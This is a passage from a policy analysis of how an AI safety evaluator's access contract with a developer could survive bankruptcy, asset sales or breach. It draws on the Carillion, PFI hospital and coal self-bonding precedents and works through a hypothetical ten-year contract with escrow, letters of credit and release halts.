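Robles granted the request on 12 August 2020 but withdrew his ruling two days later because Prime and Becerra had reached a compromise. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Central District of California's *Order Approving Stipulation Resolving Debtors' Emergency Motion* (2020) requires Prime to provide $9.35 million of charity care a year and spend about $1.6 million a year on community services, all of which may come from grants. Prime did not have to maintain an affiliation agreement that Becerra had wanted. California kept its right to enforce in its own courts the conditions Prime had originally accepted.

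Prime settled the day after it won. The parties told the court that the agreement was essential to making the sale final and satisfying Prime's lenders, so the prospect of an appeal probably gave Becerra some bargaining power. He did not concede that the disputed conditions were an interest in property, and the ruling was withdrawn, so later buyers could not rely on it as precedent.

A funder that wants an AI developer's promise to survive a bankruptcy sale could draw on both cases. A clause binding "future owners" is not enough by itself. The funder also needs either a law that imposes the duty on the buyer or a right to approve the sale. It is uncertain whether California's agreement with OpenAI over the company's safety committee would meet either condition if a buyer acquired OpenAI's models out of bankruptcy.

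### Carillion's services

Carillion cleaned hospitals, cooked school meals and maintained prisons and military housing. The Cabinet Office, which oversees the British government's main suppliers, lowered its rating of the company to red after a profit warning in July 2017. In November it proposed moving Carillion to its highest risk category, but dropped the idea after Carillion replied that this could cause it to collapse. An access contract could avoid that dilemma by requiring the developer to provide financial security at signing, since demanding cash from a company already in trouble may bankrupt it.

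In January 2018 Carillion asked the government for £223 million in short-term support. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s handling of the collapse of Carillion* (2018) sets out the four options officials considered.

| Option | Officials' estimate of the cost |
|---|---|
| Let Carillion fail and pay to keep its services running | £314 million to £374 million |
| Let Carillion fail without support | £658 million to £678 million |
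| Find buyers for its UK business first | Between a gain of £49 million and a cost of £51 million |
| Lend it money and defer its taxes | £233 million to £267 million, plus the cost of any later insolvency |

Officials thought the two cheapest options were too risky. Finding buyers would probably have taken months, and they did not trust Carillion's business plan enough to lend on it. They chose to fund a trading liquidation, in which a liquidator winds up the company while its staff keep working. Carillion entered liquidation on 15 January.

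The Cabinet Office gave £150 million to the Official Receiver, the civil servant in charge of the liquidation. The Insolvency Service said the trading liquidation would have been impossible without this money. The Cabinet Office promised to pay Carillion's employees as long as they provided services, and told them to report for work as usual. It found almost no disruption. The Ministry of Justice set up a new government company to maintain prisons.

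By May 2018 the government expected to lose £148 million on the liquidation, less than half its earlier estimate. This figure excludes the cost of replacing Carillion and the 20% premium that the liquidation's managers added to customers' bills, which many public bodies disputed. Consultants hired by Carillion said that breaking up the company might in theory have paid creditors almost seven pence in the pound, but they doubted that anyone could achieve this.

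### Two unfinished hospitals

The construction projects were harder to rescue. Carillion was building the Midland Metropolitan Hospital near Birmingham and the Royal Liverpool University Hospital under the Private Finance Initiative (PFI). Under a PFI contract, a private company borrows money to build a hospital, and once it opens, the local health service trust pays for it monthly over about 30 years. The PFI company passes the construction risk to a contractor and keeps little money in reserve.

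| | Midland Metropolitan | Royal Liverpool |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in January 2018 | About two-thirds complete | Almost complete |
| Construction cost in the original business case | £350 million | £350 million |
| Construction cost forecast in 2020 | At least £663 million | At least £724 million |
| Delay before major work resumed | 22 months | 18 months |
| Opening or completion forecast in 2020 | July 2022, almost four years late | Autumn 2022, more than five years late |
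| Estimated private losses | £279 million | £324 million |
| Change in total public cost | Up 3% | Down 1% |

These figures come from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the rescue of Carillion's PFI hospital contracts* (2020). According to the report, investors, insurers and Carillion absorbed most of the extra cost under PFI, which protected public money. The hospitals were still delayed, and the cost figures do not include the effect on patients who went on using the old buildings.

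The government also paid £42 million to the Royal Liverpool's lenders to end their contract quickly. The contract set this compensation largely by subtracting the cost of finishing the hospital from the sum due. Officials used an estimate of £117 million for that cost, based on information from the lenders and their advisers. Within months the estimate had risen to £164 million, and at that figure the government would have owed the lenders nothing. A funder that lets a failing developer pay to end a contract should get its own estimate of the cost of the remaining work before it agrees to a figure.

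### When a step-in right is useful

The PFI companies had a form of step-in right, because they could replace Carillion when it failed. Their contracts with the hospital trusts required them to finish the buildings, but they did not have enough money.

They also could not easily find a replacement builder. Potential builders refused to accept any financial risk from faults in Carillion's work, so nobody would offer a normal fixed price. They had good reason to refuse, because engineers found after Carillion's collapse that the Royal Liverpool's structure needed major strengthening, and builders had to strip out new fittings and equipment on three floors. Balfour Beatty eventually agreed a target price for the Midland Metropolitan, but the trust had to pay for hidden defects that nobody could have foreseen.

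Cleaning and catering carry less of this risk. A new operator can take on the same staff in the same kitchens, and badly cooked meals last month don't make next month's meals more expensive. The customer can also see quickly whether the service works. Some construction did continue without a break where Carillion had a joint-venture partner already obliged to take on Carillion's share. Such a partner knows the project and has agreed to the risk in advance.

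Taking over the running of a finished AI model is probably more like taking over Carillion's catering. Taking over a half-finished training run or a developer's internal monitoring would be closer to inheriting the Royal Liverpool hospital, because the new team would have to trust code and records it had not produced. An access contract could name a backup operator at signing and pay it to stay familiar with the system, as a joint-venture partner would be.

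Under section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code, a step-in right that took effect only because the developer filed for bankruptcy would probably be unenforceable. If the right took effect because the developer stopped providing the service, the automatic stay could still prevent the promisee from seizing computers or files without the court's permission.

### If an AI developer became insolvent

Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) reports that there have been "virtually no" bankruptcy cases about AI assets, so lawyers have little precedent to work from. The best-known case, involving the British-founded startup Builder.ai, was mostly about alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about its technology. In *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues consider companies that adapt someone else's model or rent access to one. They deliberately leave out companies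 that both develop a model and provide it to others, which is the case that matters most for evaluator access.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argued that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would probably bankrupt most AI startups and leave victims only partly compensated. The paper valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, a figure now long out of date, so its argument applies better to smaller developers today.

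The table below applies section 365 and the 2019 Supreme Court ruling to promises an AI developer might make. Its entries are inferences, since no court appears to have decided these points.

| Right under the contract | Probable result if the developer rejects it |
|---|---|
| Evaluators work inside the developer | Access ends and the promisee has a claim for money |
| The developer reserves computing power | Supply ends and the promisee has a claim for money |
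| Evaluators test each future model | The right ends and the promisee has a claim for money |
| A research body has a licence to run a stored copy of a model | The licensee can keep using its copy but gets no updates |
| An evaluator may publish what it has already found | The permission survives |

*Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, says a licence to model weights (the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned) probably qualifies for protection under section 365(n) if the weights are a trade secret. A contract for "access services" may not qualify. Almost everything METR and Apollo Research do inside developers is closer to a service than a licence, so they would have more protection if their contracts also licensed them to run particular models.

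A licensee can lose its rights through its own bankruptcy too. Suppose a safety nonprofit holds a non-exclusive licence to a developer's model and files for Chapter 11. Morgan Lewis explains that federal courts disagree on whether a bankrupt company can keep a licence it could not transfer to someone else. In the circuits that include California and Delaware, the nonprofit would probably need the developer's consent just to keep using the model. A sensible licence would give that consent in advance.

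### Who would control the weights

While the developer reorganised, its managers would normally keep control of the weights. If the court appointed a trustee, control would pass to the trustee, whose main duty is to get value for creditors. Lenders might also have a claim on the weights as collateral, although Baker Donelson warns that standard descriptions of collateral may not clearly cover them. In a section 363 sale, the buyer would get the weights, perhaps with user data but without the evaluators' contracts.

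A trustee would have a strong reason to keep the weights secure, because a leak could destroy much of their value to creditors. Baker Donelson notes that the weights' status as a trade secret depends on reasonable efforts to keep them secret, and that failing companies have often cut security spending and staff. But protecting the weights' value gives the trustee no reason to refuse the highest bidder, even if that buyer would be careless with them.

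The Bankruptcy Code generally bars a company from selling personal information in breach of the privacy policy in force when it filed for bankruptcy, unless the court approves the sale after an independent consumer privacy ombudsman becomes involved. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, state attorneys general and the FTC intervened over its customers' data, and the court approved a sale to a nonprofit linked to its founder. No equivalent rule appears to restrict sales that would breach an AI developer's safety policy, such as a promise to test models before release.

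### What escrow could preserve

In a software escrow, an independent agent holds a copy of a program and releases it to the customer if the supplier fails in a way the contract specifies. Baker Donelson reports growing interest in escrow of model weights, with insolvency triggering release. For the reason already given, a trigger based only on insolvency may be open to challenge. It would probably be safer to grant the licence at signing, place the copy with the agent immediately, and release it if the developer fails to provide access for a set number of days. Section 365(n) also covers agreements that supplement a licence, so it could help protect the escrow.

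Along with the weights, the agent would need the code that serves the model and its configuration files and instructions, because researchers could not run the model without them. It would also need a record of which safeguards were active during past tests, because researchers could not interpret the results without it. The developer should deposit all of this after every major release. The agent should then start the model from the deposited copy at least once a year, so that any missing file is found while the developer still employs engineers who can easily replace it.

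Escrow creates a security risk because thieves can target the extra copy of the weights. If a model could help someone mount a serious cyberattack, releasing its weights to a research group might be worse than losing access. The escrow agent could instead keep the weights in its own secure facility, run the model there, and let approved evaluators send it requests. That requires chips and staff, which a bankrupt developer cannot pay for. The parties could put money in escrow with the weights to run the model for a fixed period, much as the Cabinet Office's £150 million kept Carillion's staff at work while customers found new suppliers.

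Escrow could keep an old model available for years, but it could not give evaluators access to the buyer's next one. It also would not preserve their ability to interview staff or observe training as it happens, which are the main advantages of working inside a developer. Evaluators would need a new agreement with the buyer, or a law requiring the buyer to give them that access.

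## A ten-year access contract, worked through with numbers

When evaluators lose their access in a bankruptcy sale, the terms of their contract still determine how much money is recovered. After other events, the terms may also determine whether access continues. The contract below and all its figures are hypothetical.

A government agency pays a developer $200 million at signing towards its computing power. In return, for ten years the developer must give evaluators access and reserve computing power for outside safety researchers. At signing, the reserve costs the developer $15 million a year and evaluator access costs $5 million a year, so at those prices the payment covers the full term.

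### The core clauses

In plain words, the contract would read as follows.

1. Access. For ten years, six evaluators may use the same systems as the developer's own risk assessment staff, and never fewer than those staff could use on the day of signing.
2. New models. Before each launch, the evaluators get at least 30 days with the version the developer intends to release.
3. Reserve. Every quarter, the developer supplies enough computing power for outside researchers to run an agreed list of experiments on its newest model. It need not spend more than $30 million a year on this.
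4. Breach. An independent certifier declares a breach if access stops for 30 days, or if researchers can complete fewer than 90% of the agreed experiments in a quarter.
5. Sale. The developer may not transfer its models until the buyer has signed this contract.
6. Changes. An amendment takes effect only after the evaluators have agreed to it and the parties have published it.

Ohio uses the same 90% threshold for job targets. If the developer fell short for a quarter and then recovered, it would return only the missing share of that quarter's $5 million. For example, if researchers could run only 60% of the experiments, it would return $2 million.

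### Measuring the reserve

The parties could define the reserve as a fixed number of chip-hours, as a percentage of the developer's total computing power, or as enough computing power to do a stated job, such as running an agreed set of experiments. All three can describe the same reserve at signing, but they diverge as hardware and models change. Suppose the reserve starts at 10 million chip-hours a year, which is 1% of the developer's total. By year six, the total has grown 32-fold, the same computation costs a quarter as much, and the agreed experiments need eight times as much computation because the models are larger.

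| Measure | Reserve in year six, in chip-hours of the original chip | Share of the developer's total | Cost in year six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of chip-hours | 10 million | 0.03% | $3.75 million |
| 1% of the total | 320 million | 1% | $120 million |
| Enough for the agreed experiments | 80 million | 0.25% | $30 million |

A fixed amount of compute is the easiest commitment to check. When a new chip arrives, the parties can run the same reference job on the old and new chips to work out how much time on one equals an hour on the other. But by year six, researchers could run only an eighth of the agreed experiments with that amount.

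A reserve set as a percentage of the developer's total computing power would grow with the developer, but few developers would accept the cost. If the same trends lasted ten years, the reserve would cost about $1.8 billion in total, nine times the government's payment. The certifier would also have to know the developer's total computing power, including any it rents through partners.

The contract uses the third measure because it tracks what researchers need. Its weakness is the list of experiments, which may go out of date or become trivial as software improves. The certifier should revise the list each year after hearing from the researchers and the developer. With the $30 million cap, the developer knows the most it could have to pay, and the agency can pay for anything above that.

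### Testing and certifying

Four times a year, the certifier would request part of the reserve at 24 hours' notice and count the experiments that finished. This would catch a developer that supplies unreliable machines or keeps interrupting the researchers' work to serve customers. The certifier would also read the records of which jobs ran on which chips. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists compute allocation among the non-public information that auditors should be able to see.

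They also propose that an audit finding should lapse automatically when its key assumptions no longer hold. In this contract, a compliance certificate would lapse when the developer launched a new model or moved the reserve to different hardware, and the certifier would then test again.

The certifier should be neither the agency nor the evaluators, because either may put its relationship with the developer ahead of enforcement, as Ohio seems to have done with General Motors. Both parties could pay the certifier for all ten years in advance, so that neither could cut the funding after a bad report.

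A profession suited to checking access contracts may develop. *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in Congress from the Office of Rep. Trahan, would have licensed organisations assess whether very large developers manage catastrophic risk adequately. That task is broader and does not include checking an access contract, so the parties would still have to appoint one of these organisations themselves.

### Three designs and three events

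In the first design, the agency gives the money as a grant, and the developer signs a statement of intent with no legal force. The second design adds a clause requiring the developer to repay $20 million for each year left in the contract.

The third design backs the repayment with a letter of credit. A bank promises to pay the agency when the bank receives the certifier's declaration that the developer has stopped performing. The amount starts at $200 million and falls by $20 million a year. The developer can dispute the declaration afterwards, but the agency holds the money during the dispute.

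Under each design, the developer performs the contract in full for five years, and then one of three things happens at the start of year six. In the first case, the developer is solvent but announces that it will stop performing. In the second, it sells its models and chips to a buyer that refuses to take on the contract. In the third, it goes bankrupt and rejects the contract.

In the table, the agency's assumed recovery on an unsecured claim is 60% if the company is solvent and 10% if it is bankrupt. The 60% figure is between the 46% that Ohio recovered from General Motors and the 68% of PJM's storm charges that remained after the settlement.

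| Event in year six | Design | Sum owed | Expected recovery | Does performance continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent developer stops | Bare promise | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| | Repayment clause | $100 million | $60 million | No |
| | Repayment with letter of credit | $100 million | $100 million | No |
| Developer sells its models and chips | Bare promise | Nothing | Nothing | Only if the buyer chooses |
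| | Repayment clause | $100 million | $60 million | Only if a court enforces the sale clause |
| | Repayment with letter of credit | $100 million | $100 million | Only if a court enforces the sale clause |
| Developer goes bankrupt | Bare promise | Nothing | Nothing | No |
| | Repayment clause | $100 million | $10 million | No |
| | Repayment with letter of credit | $100 million | $100 million | No |

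The letter of credit is worth $40 million to the agency if the developer stays solvent and $90 million if it becomes insolvent, but it does nothing to preserve the evaluators' access. Only the sale clause might do that, if the agency learned of the sale in time to ask a court to stop it.

The 60% may be too low. General Motors refunded close to what a declining clause would have required, so a developer might pay most of a $100 million claim that was already proportionate.

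At a fee of 1% a year on the outstanding amount, the letter would cost $11 million over the term. The bank would also want protection in case the developer failed. It might not ask a rich developer for collateral, but it could require a financially weak one to deposit the full $200 million, which would leave that developer unable to spend the grant. The agency could instead pay a weak developer $20 million at the end of each certified year. The agency would then have nothing to recover and wouldn't need a bank, but the developer would have to find the money for chips elsewhere.

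Banks usually issue such letters for a year at a time. The contract should therefore let the agency draw the whole amount if the bank declines to renew and the developer does not supply a replacement within, say, 60 days. Otherwise the security could disappear just as the developer ran into trouble.

### What happened when coal companies guaranteed themselves

Without a letter of credit, the repayment clause resembles self-bonding in US coal mining. Under a 1977 law, a mining company must provide enough financial security for the government to restore the land if the company does not. States may accept the company's own promise to pay, called a self-bond, as that security. According to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a company could qualify with a net worth of $10 million if it had a history of solvency and its self-bonds did not exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the United States.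 Regulators in one state often did not know what a company had pledged in others. An AI developer could similarly use the same balance sheet to back promises to several funders.

Three of the largest coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with about $2 billion in self-bonds. The states then negotiated for partial protection while the companies reorganised.

| Company | Self-bonds | Amount secured during bankruptcy | Share |
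|---|---|---|---|
| Peabody Energy, three states | $1.2 billion | $176 million | 15% |
| Arch Coal, Wyoming | $485.5 million | $75 million | 15% |
| Another operator, Wyoming | $411 million | $61 million | 15% |

Peabody's figures come from Insurance Journal (2016), and Arch's come from the American Bankruptcy Institute and Earthjustice's *Environmental Groups Applaud Decision to Replace Self-Bonding with Stronger Protections*. The last row comes from GAO.

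In 2015 Wyoming ordered the third operator to replace its self-bond, but the company filed for bankruptcy before doing so. The state let it keep mining without valid security, because a working mine seemed more likely to pay for its restoration than a closed one. Peabody argued in court that replacing its self-bonds would use up all its available cash, as Insurance Journal's *Peabody Reaches Coal Mine Cleanup Deal with 3 U.S. States* (2016) reported. British officials faced the same dilemma over Carillion a year later.

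The states eventually got proper security. Peabody arranged $1.26 billion in third-party bonds in its reorganisation, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, and Arch's plan required it to replace all its self-bonds. The third operator replaced its own about 17 months after Wyoming's order. But these companies wanted to keep mining, which federal law does not allow without security. If they had closed for good, the states would have had the 15% and a claim in bankruptcy for the rest. An AI developer in the United States needs no comparable permit, so it would have less reason to replace a failed guarantee.

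Security from a third party has limits too. Mining companies forfeited more than 450 guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the restoration in 52% of cases and fell short in 22%, and officials did not yet know about the rest. Some mines had caused water pollution that nobody had included in the cost estimates. A guarantor can also fail. Alabama collected only $127,000 of $760,000 in bonds from an insolvent guarantor. The access contract should therefore require a new letter if the bank's credit rating drops below an agreed level.

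GAO recommended that Congress end self-bonding for coal, as the Bureau of Land Management had done for metal and other hardrock mines in 2001. GAO reported that Congress had not acted by February 2026.

### Bonds, insurance and deposits for AI developers

The closest precedent for an access contract is the performance bond, which is common in construction. A surety company guarantees the contractor's work and pays if the contractor fails to do it. Coal regulators can also let a surety restore the land instead of paying. A surety for an AI developer could rent chips for the researchers, but it could not give evaluators access to a model that only the developer has.

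*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes deposits for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a customer's behalf. The customer's fee stays in escrow until an evaluation confirms the work. If the agent will handle the customer's money, the provider puts up collateral first. This works for a single transaction, but a ten-year duty would tie up the collateral for far longer.

Most other proposals are meant to compensate the victims of an AI disaster, so they would pay nothing if a developer merely locked out its evaluators. They could still support access indirectly if an insurer made outside evaluation a condition of cover. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues for compulsory insurance limited to catastrophic risks. He wants the few major developers to be covered by a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (one owned by its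 policyholders), and would bar developers from relying on an insurer they wholly control.

Insurance can make a company less careful, because someone else pays for its accidents. Trout thinks a specialised insurer could outweigh this by monitoring developers and charging more for risky conduct. But insurers have little experience to draw on when pricing the risk of an AI catastrophe, and those that compete for customers may relax their conditions.

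The amount of cover is also limited, and Trout puts the most any company can buy at about $20 billion. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model law on strict liability, claims that losses from a single failure could exceed what any insurer can absorb. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests that the government insure developers against losses on that scale and charge fees based on experts' estimates of each developer's risk, which would help pay for safety research. The public would then carry the largest losses, and errors in the estimates would make the fees too high or too low.

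Catastrophe bonds would pass some of the risk to investors, who receive a high return but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers typically use them for hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes extending them to AI. Investors might demand a very high return for this, because an AI disaster could also bring down technology shares, whereas a hurricane in Florida has little effect on an investor's other holdings.

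An essay in Lawfare proposes that when a leading AI developer cannot pay damages, the other leading developers cover the shortfall, each in proportion to how risky it is. Mining companies pay into similar pools in several coal states. A pool would give developers a reason to care whether their rivals behave safely. But it might also make careful companies pay for careless ones, and an industry-wide slump could leave every member short of money at the same time.

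### Why repayment barely deters a large developer

Suppose the developer has revenue of $40 billion in year six. The $100 million it would owe is less than one day's sales.

The developer would also save more by breaching than it would have to repay. With the reserve at its cap of $30 million a year and evaluator access at $5 million a year, the last five years would cost it $175 million. By the earlier formula, breach would be profitable even if the certifier were sure to detect it and the agency collected in full. With a letter of credit and a 90% chance of detection, the sum owed would have to exceed $194 million to deter breach, nearly twice the value of the unexpired years. An American court might treat the excess as a penalty.

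A launch date can matter more than either figure. If a new model will bring in $5 billion a year, skipping the evaluators' 30 days brings forward about $410 million in sales.

### Remedies that do not depend on repayment

The agency's government could respond to a breach by barring new orders and renewals. Suppose it spends $500 million a year on the developer's products, and the developer earns $150 million in profit from those sales. The developer could then lose up to $250 million in the first year, counting the repayment, and the breach would no longer be profitable. Brundage and colleagues recommend the related step of writing audit requirements into public purchasing, especially in health and defence.

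But the government may need the product, as the Pentagon needed Claude. Barring new orders would disrupt public services less than cancelling existing ones. The bar should take effect when the certifier declares a breach, so that no official has to choose to impose it, and anyone who waives it should publish their reasons.

Automatic publication is cheaper. The certifier would post each declaration within five working days, along with the number of requests the developer had refused. Like the quarterly report suggested earlier for embedded evaluators, this works best against a gradual loss of access, but it has little effect on a developer whose customers do not care what is published. If the developer has agreed to publication in advance, it should also survive a bankruptcy better than a duty to provide new access.

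A halt on release most directly counters the temptation to save time by shutting evaluators out. The developer would agree not to launch a model until the evaluators had tested it for 30 days. A court might also be more willing to forbid a launch than to supervise months of cooperation, because it can easily check whether a product is on sale. At OpenAI, the contract could require the company to send the certifier's declaration to the Foundation's safety committee, which already has the power to stop a release.

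The halt should end after 30 days of real access, whatever the evaluators conclude, so that they cannot block a product by working slowly. It also needs an exception for urgent security fixes. The halt would not stop the developer from using the model internally, and the developer could still withhold the researchers' computing power without delaying a launch. The purchasing bar would have to address that.

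### Whether a developer would sign

The developer can refuse these terms, under which it would spend about $300 million over ten years in return for $200 million at signing. The deal can still be reasonable because the developer gets the money first. If raising money costs it 10% a year, and the reserve's cost rises steadily from $15 million to $30 million over the first five years, the ten years of spending are equivalent to about $193 million at signing. The fee for the letter of credit adds about $8 million, bringing the total to $202 million. A developer that considered only the money would therefore accept the repayment clause but refuse the letter. The agency could avoid this by paying the fee itself.

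Some theoretical evidence suggests that companies will accept costly commitments. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a competition in which developers can promise to donate much of any extremely large profit. In the model, companies benefit from joining in a wide range of scenarios, join more often when the competition is more dangerous, and rarely want to withdraw after learning how capable their rivals are. This result may not carry over to access contracts. A developer pays under a windfall clause only if it becomes enormously profitable, whereas an access contract costs money from the first year and may delay a launch while rivals go ahead.

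A developer that is confident it will perform has little to fear from strict remedies, so they may mainly deter developers that expect to leave. In that case the agency would sign up the most cooperative companies and learn nothing about the rest. A cautious developer might also refuse to sign because it cannot predict the price of chips in year ten. Offering $100 million for five years would halve the initial letter of credit and remove the years that are hardest to forecast. The agency should be slower to give up automatic publication, which does almost no harm to a developer that keeps its promises.
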